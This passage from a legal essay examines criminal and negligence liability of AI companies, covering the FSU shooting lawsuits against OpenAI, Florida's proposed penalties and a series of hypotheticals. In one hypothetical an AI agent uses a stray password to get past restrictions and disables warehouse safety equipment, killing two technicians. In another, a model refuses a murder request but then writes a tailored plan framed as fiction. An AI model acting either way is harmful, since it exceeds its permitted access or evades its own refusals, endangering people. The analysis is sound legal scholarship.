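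Ikner's trial has moved from October 2026 to June 8, 2027. His lawyers have asked the state for whatever it learned from the ChatGPT investigation, including anything that might help him contest his guilt or get a lighter sentence, and the two sides argued over evidence at a hearing on December 1, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. This is awkward for Florida, because if its prosecutors argue that ChatGPT counselled the killings, Ikner's lawyers can use that argument to ask a jury to spare his life.

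### What an accomplice must know and want

Under Florida's standard jury instruction on principals, a person who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if he consciously intended that the crime be done and did or said something that was meant to help and did help. A locksmith who teaches a class is therefore not guilty of burglary if a student later burgles a house, even if he always thought that one of his students might be a thief.

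For OpenAI to be guilty of murder as a principal, a human at the company would probably have to have wanted Ikner to shoot people. Uthmeier has not claimed that anyone did. He has said that people must be held accountable if they knew that such events "might take place" and let the business continue for profit. That describes recklessness, a serious accusation that falls short of the intent the jury instruction requires.

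The US Supreme Court took a similar view of general knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, the man's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The justices unanimously held that the companies had not aided the attack merely by knowing that terrorists used their platforms and doing too little to remove them. This was a civil case, but the Court drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting. It also stressed that the platforms had treated the terrorists' posts like everyone else's. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a prosecutor could argue that its help is less passive.

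Manslaughter is a more plausible charge. Florida prosecutors can bring it for a death caused by "culpable negligence", which means a gross disregard for human life and does not require intent to kill. Uthmeier's questions about who knew what make more sense for this charge. If a manager had read a report that ChatGPT was helping users plan shootings and had cancelled a fix to save money, a prosecutor could at least put that to a jury. The manager's knowledge would be much less damaging if the report had led to months of work on better safeguards.

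OpenAI's staff knew more about the shooter who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's messages, and the Wall Street Journal reported that employees were alarmed enough to consider calling the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company closed the account in June 2025 but did not report it, because it judged that the messages did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. The shooter later opened a second account.

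Even those facts do not amount to aiding murder under Florida's test. The employees knew about one dangerous person, but nothing suggests they wanted the attack to happen. Criminal law also rarely punishes people for failing to act unless they had a legal duty to act, such as a parent's duty to feed a child. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if an employee read such messages, understood them and left the account running while the model kept giving advice. The company would then be knowingly providing help, and its lawyers could no longer argue that nobody knew.

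### How a company can be guilty of a crime

A company has no mind, so courts treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, under a doctrine called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose employees had paid illegal rebates to a sugar shipper, and federal courts have applied the rule broadly ever since. The rule applies when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a driver for a paint factory dumps solvent into a river to save the disposal fee, the factory can be guilty along with him, even if its handbook forbids dumping.

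Many states make it harder to convict a company of a serious crime. They follow the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes, and generally convict only if the company's directors or a senior manager committed, ordered or recklessly tolerated the offence. In those states, the driver's act would not be enough for a homicide charge against the factory.

Uthmeier is right that "there's nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct". Florida has charged a company with murder before. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades and killed all 110 people on board, after SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had sent oxygen generators as cargo without making them safe. State prosecutors charged SabreTech with 110 counts of murder and 110 of manslaughter. The company eventually pleaded no contest to a single hazardous waste charge and agreed to give $500,000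 to charity, and the prosecutors dropped the other charges.

A prosecutor could argue that an AI system should be treated like an employee. On this theory, ChatGPT "worked" for OpenAI when it answered Ikner, and it did so for the company's benefit, because that is how OpenAI makes money. If courts accepted this, the prosecutor would not have to prove what anyone at OpenAI knew, because both the guilty act and the guilty mind would be the system's, and the company would be liable for them.

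However, respondeat superior passes an employee's guilt up to the company, so it requires a guilty employee. An AI system cannot fill that role because it is not a legal person, has not agreed to work under the company's direction, and cannot be charged separately. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. When a robot arm crushes a factory worker, prosecutors look at what the managers did about the guard rail. An AI agent may be much more capable than a robot arm, but it is also an instrument under present law.

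The same problem arises with knowledge. If a customer tells a shop assistant that he wants a knife to stab his wife, the assistant knows it, and a court may treat her employer as knowing it too. But as far as anyone has shown, Ikner's messages reached only software. A model's output can be evidence of what information was on the company's computers, but it does not prove that a person knew of it.

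When no single employee knew enough to make a company guilty, prosecutors sometimes combine what several employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston let a jury combine what different employees of the Bank of New England knew about a customer's cash withdrawals and the duty to report them. Each fact was still known to a person. Counting the contents of a chatbot's conversations would be a much larger step, because OpenAI would then be treated as knowing everything that hundreds of millions of users had typed, including fiction about murder.

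Courts treat a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if he knew it. If executives heard that a model was helping to plan murders and told their staff to stop reading the flagged conversations, they could not use their ignorance as a defense. The subpoenas for internal policies might turn up evidence of such avoidance, though a policy of not reading private messages may just as easily have an innocent explanation.

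A company's guilt does not by itself make its managers guilty. To convict the head of safety of manslaughter, a prosecutor has to show what she herself knew and did. This is difficult when one team finds a risk, another designs the filter and a third sets the release date, and each team may have behaved fairly sensibly.

### The misuse case

In the misuse case, a charge against the company as the killer's accomplice would fail because nobody at the company intended to kill. In Ohio, an accomplice must have the state of mind required for the offence, which for murder is normally a purpose to kill. The company's managers knew from the testers' report that some users would obtain dangerous help, but they did not want the crimes any more than gun dealers want the crimes they know will be committed with a few of their guns.

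The flag on the ninth day is of limited use to the prosecutor because no one at the company had read it. If an employee had read it that morning and done nothing, the prosecutor could prove knowledge but still not purpose. Ohio is unusual in making it an offence to fail to report a known felony, but the offence covers only felonies that someone has committed or is committing. On the ninth day, the man may only have been planning one.

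Reckless homicide is the more serious possibility. In Ohio a person is reckless if he sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it with "heedless indifference". The managers saw a risk, but they installed the filter and employed people to review what it caught, which is hard to call heedless. The prosecutor would want to know how long the review queue was. The charge would be much stronger if managers had learned that urgent flags waited a week and had then cut the number of reviewers.

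Ohio also holds a company guilty of an offence like this only if its directors or a senior manager were at fault, though the managers who approved the release might well be senior enough. The prosecutor would then have to prove causation. The user chose to kill, and courts often treat a free and deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the link between an earlier mistake and the death. The company would add that the user could have learned about the poison elsewhere. The prosecutor could answer that the plan was tailored to the victim's heart condition and working hours, and that a stranger's murder is exactly what the refusals were meant to prevent. This is a reasonable answer, but a conviction still seems unlikely.

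A charge based on criminal negligence fits poorly, because Ohio's offence of negligent homicide covers only deaths caused with a deadly weapon or dangerous ordnance, and writing a plan does not obviously count as using either.

### The malfunction case

Murder charges against the companies and their staff would not fit the technicians' deaths at the California warehouse. Nobody intended the deaths. California also treats a killing as murder when the killer consciously disregards a danger to life, but no one at the three companies had thought about the ammonia fans.

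Involuntary manslaughter is a realistic charge. California prosecutors must show that the defendant acted in a reckless way that created a high risk of death or serious injury, and that a reasonable person would have known it. They do not have to prove that the defendant saw the risk, as they would for reckless homicide in Ohio. Companies can also be convicted. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started the fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. A judge fined it about $3.5 million, and no executive went to prison.

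The deployer is in the worst position, because its managers ignored the advice on human approval and never warned the warehouse. They could also have read the developer's figure of 6 in 400 for stray passwords. If the deployer had 200 customers who each ran one such job a month, that rate of 1.5 percent would produce about three incidents a month.

Its lawyers would answer that using a stray password is very different from killing someone. Most of those incidents would be harmless, and a jury would have to find a high risk of death, a much stricter test than ordinary carelessness. The deployer's choice of customers could decide the case. Leaving out the approval step would be foolish at worst in an agent that organizes calendars, but it could plausibly be criminal in one meant for cold-storage warehouses, many of which use ammonia.

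The developer knew more than anyone, but it published the figure and recommended a precaution that would probably have saved the technicians. A prosecutor would have to argue that nobody should have sold a model with that failure rate for use near safety equipment, and few juries would convict on that argument. Using the developer's own tests as the main evidence against it might also lead other companies to run fewer tests.

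The warehouse manager gave a lawful instruction to a product he had no particular reason to distrust. Somebody at the warehouse carelessly left the password where the agent could find it, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that a reasonable person would have seen this as a high risk to life.

The agent's awareness does not help the prosecutor convict any of them. If a human employee of the deployer had written the agent's log, the prosecutor could charge him and perhaps the deployer too. Because software wrote it, the log is evidence only of what the companies had put on the market. Replacing the employee with an agent therefore makes a conviction harder, even though the technicians died in the same way.

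### Prosecutions over automated driving

American prosecutors have already handled cases in which someone died while a computer was doing much of the driving. In the best-known cases, they charged the person in the driver's seat.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Federal crash investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. They also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

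A county attorney announced in 2019 that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and gave almost no explanation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The driver in the California case was an ordinary customer. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when the car left a freeway in Gardena, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, which tells drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the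 wheel.

Prosecutors prefer to charge drivers because those cases are easier to prove. Drivers already have a legal duty to watch the road, and a video or a phone record may be enough to prove that they didn't. To convict the manufacturer, prosecutors must prove that particular engineers or executives disregarded a grave risk. They usually need expert witnesses to do this, and they face very good lawyers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a burning Pinto in 1978, and a jury acquitted the company.

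The comparison is only partly reassuring for the companies in the malfunction case. No one was supervising the agent at the warehouse, so a prosecutor could not simply charge a human supervisor and would have to look harder at the deployer. If the deployer had kept the approval step, the agent might have asked the warehouse manager at two in the morning whether it could change some settings, and he might have pressed "yes" without reading the request. He would then have been the obvious person to charge. Human approval is a sensible precaution, but it can also shift the criminal risk from the company that designed the prompt to the person who answers it.

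### Florida's proposed penalties

On September 8, 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law to make these prosecutions easier. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. According to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, it would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product. The test would be whether the company has "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of business in Florida.

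Uthmeier conceded that "you can't lock up a company", but monitoring and suspension would go further than the fine PG&E paid. The control test would also cover both the developer and the deployer of a product like the warehouse agent. That avoids having to pick a single Responsible Person, which Abbott and Sarch wanted to do.

The proposal had no text at that point, and the legislature will not take it up before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. The Capitolist (2026) points out that Uthmeier's office did not specify what level of knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If they must still prove that someone at the company intended the crime, the law would add penalties but rarely lead to convictions that Florida cannot already obtain. If they need not prove any fault, a company could be guilty of a crime it had done its best to prevent.

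The meaning of "participate" is just as uncertain. Diario Las Américas' *Florida apunta contra empresas tecnológicas por delitos con inteligencia artificial* notes that nobody has explained how courts would distinguish a generic answer from concrete help with a crime, or a journalist's question from a criminal's. The plan in the misuse case used the victim's real street and heart condition, so it would count as concrete help under any sensible definition. An answer about when a student union is busy is much harder to classify.

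Companies facing such a law would probably read more of their users' messages and report more of them. Uthmeier wants this, and has said that Ikner's questions should have alerted the police. But for each user planning a murder, a great many others must send similar messages for harmless reasons, such as writing a crime novel, worrying about a child or venting anger. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* lists privacy and free speech among the questions the proposal leaves open. A law that punished only concrete help that the company knew about would raise fewer of these problems, but it would not cover cases like Ikner's if nobody at OpenAI saw the messages.

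A law on aiding crimes also probably would not cover the malfunction case. Someone must commit a crime before anyone can aid it, and no human did in the warehouse case, except perhaps the deployer. Uthmeier has spoken more loosely of penalties for companies "when their chatbots break the law". If the bill used that wording, a court could apply the fictive test, asking whether a human in the agent's place would have committed an offence, such as using a computer without permission.

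### Criminal liability without fault

Some people would go further and hold a company that deploys an AI system responsible for the system's acts as though the company had done them itself. The company would be liable under both criminal and civil law, even if nobody there was careless. Where a crime requires intent, the court would look for intent in the AI system. This is essentially respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do on the job, with the AI system in the employee's place.

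Its supporters argue that the deployer is usually best placed to prevent the harm, and that a rule based on fault encourages it to collect paperwork showing how careful it was. A company that must pay regardless of its paperwork has a reason to make the product safer. It also has less reason to avoid testing, because a bad test result no longer turns an innocent company into a guilty one. The developer's 6 in 400 illustrates this advantage over negligence rules. A deployer also could not escape liability by using a model that someone else had published for free.

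The usual objection is a comparison with dogs. If a man's dog bites a visitor, it is fair for him to pay for the stitches. If the dog has bitten people before and he let it run loose, he may deserve punishment for his carelessness. But it would be absurd to convict him of assault as if he had bitten the visitor himself. Civil law moves a loss from the person who suffered it to someone better able to bear or prevent it. This can be fair even when nobody did wrong, but a criminal conviction is a judgment that the defendant deserves blame.

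Supporters can reply that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies are held responsible for their employees' crimes. The reply has some force, since an AI agent can do things a dog cannot, such as search shared drives for passwords. But the employee is normally guilty as well, and prosecutors seldom charge a whole company over a single offence by a junior employee. Many states would not allow such a charge for a serious crime. The proposed rule would therefore treat companies more harshly for what their software does than for what their employees do.

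Looking for intent in the AI system would also bring back the difficulties Abbott and Sarch found when they considered punishing AI directly. A company held to have the warehouse agent's state of mind might be guilty of a computer offence and possibly of manslaughter, but only after a long argument between experts. In the misuse case, the model refused to help with a murder and then wrote what looked like a plot for a novel. The company could plausibly say that its model had no intent to kill either, so the rule might not produce a conviction in the case where the public would most want one.

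A simpler version would not require intent, and there are precedents for that. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, because rats had got into food in its Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so, not that he intended or personally caused it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. He was fined $250. Courts accept offences like this mainly for food, medicines and similar dangers to the public, and more readily when the penalties are light.

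A legislature could write a comparable offence for AI, such as deploying an agent that disables safety equipment without human approval. The deployer in the malfunction case, and perhaps its chief executive, would then be guilty, and the court would not have to decide what, if anything, the agent knew. Because this would be a safety offence, the law would not have to treat the chief executive as having killed two people.

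Such an offence would still need an effective penalty. A fine of a few thousand dollars would not deter a developer worth billions, and a fine of many millions would bankrupt the deployer. Companies could also put each risky agent into a subsidiary with hardly any assets, so that only the subsidiary is convicted. If fines were the only punishment, it would be unclear why the state should use the criminal law at all, since the families could sue for damages and keep the money themselves. The best justification is probably that a criminal court can also place a monitor inside the company for years and imprison an executive who was reckless.

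## Negligence: what a victim must prove

To convict someone at an AI company of manslaughter, a prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind or something close to gross carelessness. A victim's family suing the company for negligence has to show only that it was probably careless and that its carelessness probably caused the death. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

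To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove five things. Suppose a restaurant owner knows that one of his stairs is loose but doesn't fix it, and a customer falls on it and breaks her wrist. He owed her reasonable care because she was his customer (duty), and he failed to take it (breach). She would not have fallen if he had repaired the stair (factual cause), and a fall is the kind of accident you would expect from a loose stair (proximate cause). The fifth element is damage, which here is her broken wrist.

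Damage is easy to prove when someone has died. Wrongful-death statutes let close relatives claim for lost income and, in many states, for lost companionship. Nobody can claim damages for a near miss, however careless the defendant was. For example, if an AI agent uses an exposed password without causing harm, the developer owes no damages.

### Duty

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury generally owes reasonable care to the people it could foreseeably injure, even strangers. In 1916 New York's highest court held that Buick owed this duty to a man who had bought his car from a dealer and crashed when a wheel collapsed. The technicians in the malfunction case had never dealt with the developer or the deployer either, but a malfunctioning agent in a warehouse could obviously hurt them, so a judge would probably find a duty easily.

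The misuse case is harder because the danger came from the user. American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. If a woman hears her neighbour through the wall threatening to kill his brother and does nothing, the brother's family cannot sue her.

Courts make exceptions for some relationships. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other states have since adopted some version of this duty.

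Rather than depend on an exception, the partner's widow would argue that the developer was unlike the silent neighbour because its own model wrote the murder plan. Courts are more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own product added to the danger, but they do not always do so. For example, according to a standard summary of American tort law that Ramakrishnan quotes, courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licences, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

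Judges make these no-duty rulings because they think imposing a duty would burden ordinary business too much. Such a ruling ends the suit before a jury hears any evidence. An Ohio judge could decide that chatbot companies have no duty to screen out murderers, and the widow would never get to ask about the review queue. That would be harsh, because the model tailored its plan to her husband's heart condition.

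### Breach and the Hand formula

Once a duty exists, the court must decide how much care was enough. The best-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability (P) of an accident multiplied by the loss (L) it would cause, or B < PL.

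Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a safety measure that would prevent a disaster. Without the measure, the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the loss would be $50 billion. PL, the probability multiplied by the loss, is $50 million. Because the measure costs less than that, leaving it out is negligent.

This assumes the measure would remove the risk completely. Its value depends on how much of the risk it would remove, so if it would prevent only a third of such disasters, it would be worth about $17 million, and the developer could leave it out without being negligent.

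Juries seldom do this arithmetic. A judge normally tells them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. But the formula shows roughly what the lawyers would argue about. Suppose the company in the misuse case could have had every urgent flag read within an hour by spending another $4 million a year on reviewers. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. If faster review would prevent one killing every two years, it would prevent an average of $6.5 million of harm a year, and under the formula the company was negligent not to pay for it. If it would prevent one every ten years, the figure falls to $1.3 million, which is less than the reviewers would cost, so the company was not negligent. The result depends almost entirely on how many killings faster review would prevent. Nobody knows that number, so each side would hire experts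 to estimate it.

The deployer in the malfunction case has a weaker defense. With 200 customers, it could expect about 36 stray-password incidents a year. If one such incident in a thousand kills two people, the expected loss is a little over $900,000 a year. If keeping the approval step would have cost the deployer $200,000 a year in lost customers, leaving it out was negligent, even if tired managers would have approved half of the dangerous requests.

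The developer would say that it published the figure and told customers to require approval. The families' best answer is that the developer could have built the approval step into the model's tools so that customers could not remove it. A written warning costs less than a built-in approval step, but it does less good when the developer can guess that many customers will ignore it.

### When no precaution would have worked

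The formula also produces a result that many people find unfair. Suppose the safety measure in the first example costs $60 million instead of $20 million. The developer can leave it out without being negligent, because it costs more than the $50 million it is expected to save. If the disaster happens, the victims have lost $50 billion and the developer owes them nothing. If a hundred companies each took such a risk every year, there would be one disaster every ten years on average, and each time the company would have behaved reasonably by the formula's standard.

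The same thing happens when nobody knows of a precaution that would have worked. If the developer in the malfunction case had tried every available training method and built in an approval step, and the agent had found a new way around it, the families would have trouble naming anything the developer should have done differently. They could argue that it should not have sold the model at all, but courts rarely accept that argument in a negligence case, because they usually judge how carefully a company did something rather than whether it should have done it.

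Lawyers call the risk that remains after reasonable care "residual risk". Cars and ladders carry it too, but it is probably much larger for AI agents, because their developers do not yet know how to make them reliably obey restrictions. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, under which a company pays even if it was careful, would cover harm from this risk.

### Factual cause

A plaintiff must also show that the death would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology at Northeastern University, doubts that the current suits against chatbot companies will change the industry as the tobacco settlements did, partly because causation is hard to prove. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, he asks what "your actual causal theory" is of how the technology harmed a particular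 person.

Causation is easier to assess when tied to a specific precaution. The agent's actions undoubtedly led to the technicians' deaths, but if the deployer was careless in leaving out the approval step, the families must show that the step would probably have saved the two men. If the request would have said only "Change fan schedule?" and the warehouse manager would have approved it half asleep, the missing step did not cause the deaths. The families would do better to argue that a careful deployer would have shown him a request that mentioned ammonia.

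In the misuse case, the company would say that the man had a grudge and would have killed his partner without the model's help. The widow can answer that without the model's detailed plan, he might have failed or lost his nerve. She can also argue that if a reviewer had read the flag on the ninth day, the company would have had two days to close the account and call the police. She would have to persuade a jury that the police would probably have acted in time, which they do not always do, as Tarasoff's family found.

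### When a crime breaks the chain

Proximate cause limits liability to the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. A cook who keeps a tin of rat poison next to the flour is liable if the poison gets into the bread, but not if the tin falls off the shelf and breaks someone's toe.

Courts used to treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation almost automatically. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railroad had spilled gasoline in a street, a man struck a match, and the explosion injured a bystander. The state's highest court said the railroad was liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had lit the gasoline on purpose, because the railroad had no reason to expect such a crime.

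Modern courts are more likely to ask whether the crime was foreseeable. In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for Deborah Kitchen, whose former boyfriend had bought a rifle at a K-Mart while very drunk and shot her with it. The court held that if a shop sells a gun to a buyer it knows is drunk, it can be liable to the person he shoots. The shooting did not break the chain of causation, because the risk of a shooting was the reason not to sell him the gun.

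This reasoning helps the widow in the misuse case. If the developer was negligent in not fixing the fiction loophole or the slow queue, the risk of murder is what made it negligent. But K-Mart's clerk saw the drunk man in person, whereas no one at the developer had read the messages. The developer's lawyers would argue that it could foresee murders in general but not this one. Courts differ on how specific the warning must be.

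No user committed a crime in the malfunction case, so the companies would rely on arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which California's AB 316 still allows. They would probably lose, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. It is not hard to foresee that an agent that gets around restrictions in industrial buildings may disable something that keeps people safe.

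The developer could also argue that the deployer's later carelessness broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the deaths. That argument rarely succeeds if the carelessness was foreseeable, and a developer should foresee that customers will turn off annoying prompts. A jury could still assign most of the blame to the deployer, which has only $5 million of insurance.

### The Florida State University suit

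Families and survivors of the shooting at Florida State University are now testing several of these rules in court. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. Her claims include wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

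Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) describes hundreds of chats between Ikner and ChatGPT over several months. Ikner allegedly said he was lonely and depressed, asked about suicide, uploaded photographs of guns and discussed earlier school shootings, including one at his own university. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting there. ChatGPT described the likely news coverage and political reaction. When he asked how the courts would treat the shooter, it described that too.

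The suit claims that OpenAI's system received all these warning signs but never flagged the conversations for a human reviewer. The *Complaint* says that, taken together, they would have alarmed "any thinking human". Amy Willbanks, one of the family's lawyers, argues in FOX 13 News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI claims that ChatGPT helped suspect plan FSU mass shooting* that a person who heard Ikner's plans would have told someone else. Because this is a claim about carelessness, it does not require proof that an OpenAI employee read the messages. It is enough to show that a careful company would have built a system that brought them to an employee's attention.

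The *Complaint* lists precautions that it says were available, such as software that classifies a user's intentions, real-time detection of warning signs and more automatic referral to human staff. It also argues that the possible harm outweighs the burden of preventing it, which is the comparison in the Hand formula. OpenAI already takes some of these precautions. According to Gold, the company said in April that when its internal system flags an account, a human reviewer considers whether to notify the authorities.

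OpenAI denies that it could have known of the plan. In September it also told the court that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, Law360 reports. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) describes an October filing against three of the suits, in which OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product. Joshi denies that the First Amendment protects the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

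OpenAI's point about duty is serious if the case is about a failure to warn, because the law does not ordinarily hold people liable for saying nothing. Joshi's lawyers can answer that Florida courts find a duty where the defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. The *Complaint* similarly says that ChatGPT created a "zone of danger". It also says that OpenAI took on a duty of care to humanity through its stated mission. This argument seems weak, since a broad mission statement is not much like a promise to protect a particular person.

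Causation may be an even bigger problem for Joshi. ChatGPT allegedly explained how to load a shotgun and turn off its safety, but by her own account the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner used a handgun instead. That advice therefore did not cause her husband's death. ChatGPT also told Ikner about the handgun and said that the student union was busiest at lunchtime, which most students could have guessed. Her claim that the chatbot encouraged him could matter more than any single fact it gave him, but a jury would have to decide what he would have done without that encouragement.

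Timing also matters for the failure to raise an alarm. Ikner arrived in a campus parking garage at about 11:00 and began shooting at about 11:57. If only that day's messages were alarming enough to report, a reviewer would have had a few hours at most. The messages from the month before would have left plenty of time but were more ambiguous, since many people who are curious about school shootings do not commit one.

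The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have a stronger claim about warnings, because OpenAI's staff had flagged that shooter's account. They allege that the company knew of the plan eight months before the attack (CNA, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In November OpenAI told a federal court in California that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

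A therapist knows a few dozen patients well and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom no employee will ever hear about. But OpenAI is harder to distinguish from a therapist once its staff have picked out one user and discussed calling the police. CNA also reports that mental health experts help OpenAI assess borderline cases. A duty limited to accounts that staff have reviewed would be fairly narrow, but it would give companies a reason to review fewer accounts. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the review system as a whole was reasonable.

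The plaintiffs in Florida have since amended their suits. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, November 25, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. When it does, it will assume that the allegations are true and decide whether they would entitle anyone to damages. If the plaintiffs win at that stage, they could demand OpenAI's internal documents but would still have to prove that it was negligent.

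### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence, although most legal scholars who write about AI want to replace it with something stricter. The main reason is that a general-purpose model can do so many things that rules for defective products or unusually dangerous activities cover only some of the ways it can cause harm. Those rules may not apply when a thief steals a model that its developer guarded badly, or when a developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company. The duty to take reasonable care covers all of these situations.

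He also worries that models would stop giving useful answers. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft even though its model only taught coding well. In another example, a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user misuses an answer to harm himself, it will make the model refuse far too often, because it would bear the whole cost of a harmful answer but gets only part of the benefit of a good one.

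Supporters of strict liability reply that the government could subsidise AI for the benefits it brings. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer that received a large general subsidy would still save money each time its model declined a risky question. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would help, and he doubts that any agency could run one. He also argues that if a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, it loses everything under strict liability whether or not it was careful, but under negligence it might keep its assets if it took good precautions.

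The argument about useful answers is convincing for misuse, where the same answer can help a thousand people and one criminal, but much less convincing for malfunctions. Nobody benefits from an agent that switches off gas detectors, and a rule that made companies more cautious about this would do little damage. Ramakrishnan partly accepts the point. He thinks strict liability for clear malfunctions would avoid most of his objections, but he believes courts can get nearly the same result by changing negligence law.

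He also says the view that developers should never be liable for misuse is indefensible. He considers a case in which a user dies by suicide after the model gave him dangerous information, and the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected his distress. He writes that courts might set a high bar for such claims but should not rule them out. The Florida plaintiffs make a similar argument about a killing.

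### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan first proposes changing the duty requirement. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property well, but it mostly does not cover purely financial or emotional harm. This leaves what he calls a remedial black hole. If a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because the agent cannot be sued and the developer had no duty to protect the customer from financial loss.

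He wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. This uses the fictive approach again, here to decide what a company must guard against. The company would still be liable only if it had been careless. He does not want a general duty to avoid financial loss, because it would be far too broad. It could, for instance, make a coding teacher liable for a pupil's later frauds.

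The change would make no difference to the technicians' families, because ordinary negligence already covers death. It would matter if the leak had stopped before they arrived and nobody was hurt, but the warehouse closed for two days to check its safety systems and lost $90,000. The warehouse might have a claim under its contract with the deployer, but under present law it would struggle to recover anything from the developer. Under Ramakrishnan's rule it could sue the developer, because a human consultant who used a stray password to enter the safety controller would probably have committed a computer crime. It would still need to prove that the developer was careless.

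Ramakrishnan argues that developers should owe this duty because they made the agent and shaped how it acts, so they are more closely involved than someone who merely sold a tool to a wrongdoer. He also cites a 2023 case in which New York's highest court allowed a similar claim against an investment bank that should have known that one of its employees might commit fraud. Finally, many developers have promised governments that they would guard against such behaviour, and he thinks courts could hold them to it. The comparison with the bank is more persuasive than the argument from promises. He admits that the victims did not rely on those promises, and companies may make fewer voluntary promises if they can be sued over them.

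### The malfunction doctrine

His second change concerns proof of breach. A victim usually has to find out what a company did wrong, which may take years of document requests and expensive experts. Negligence law already lets victims of some accidents skip this step. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong upstairs, but the court held that barrels do not fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

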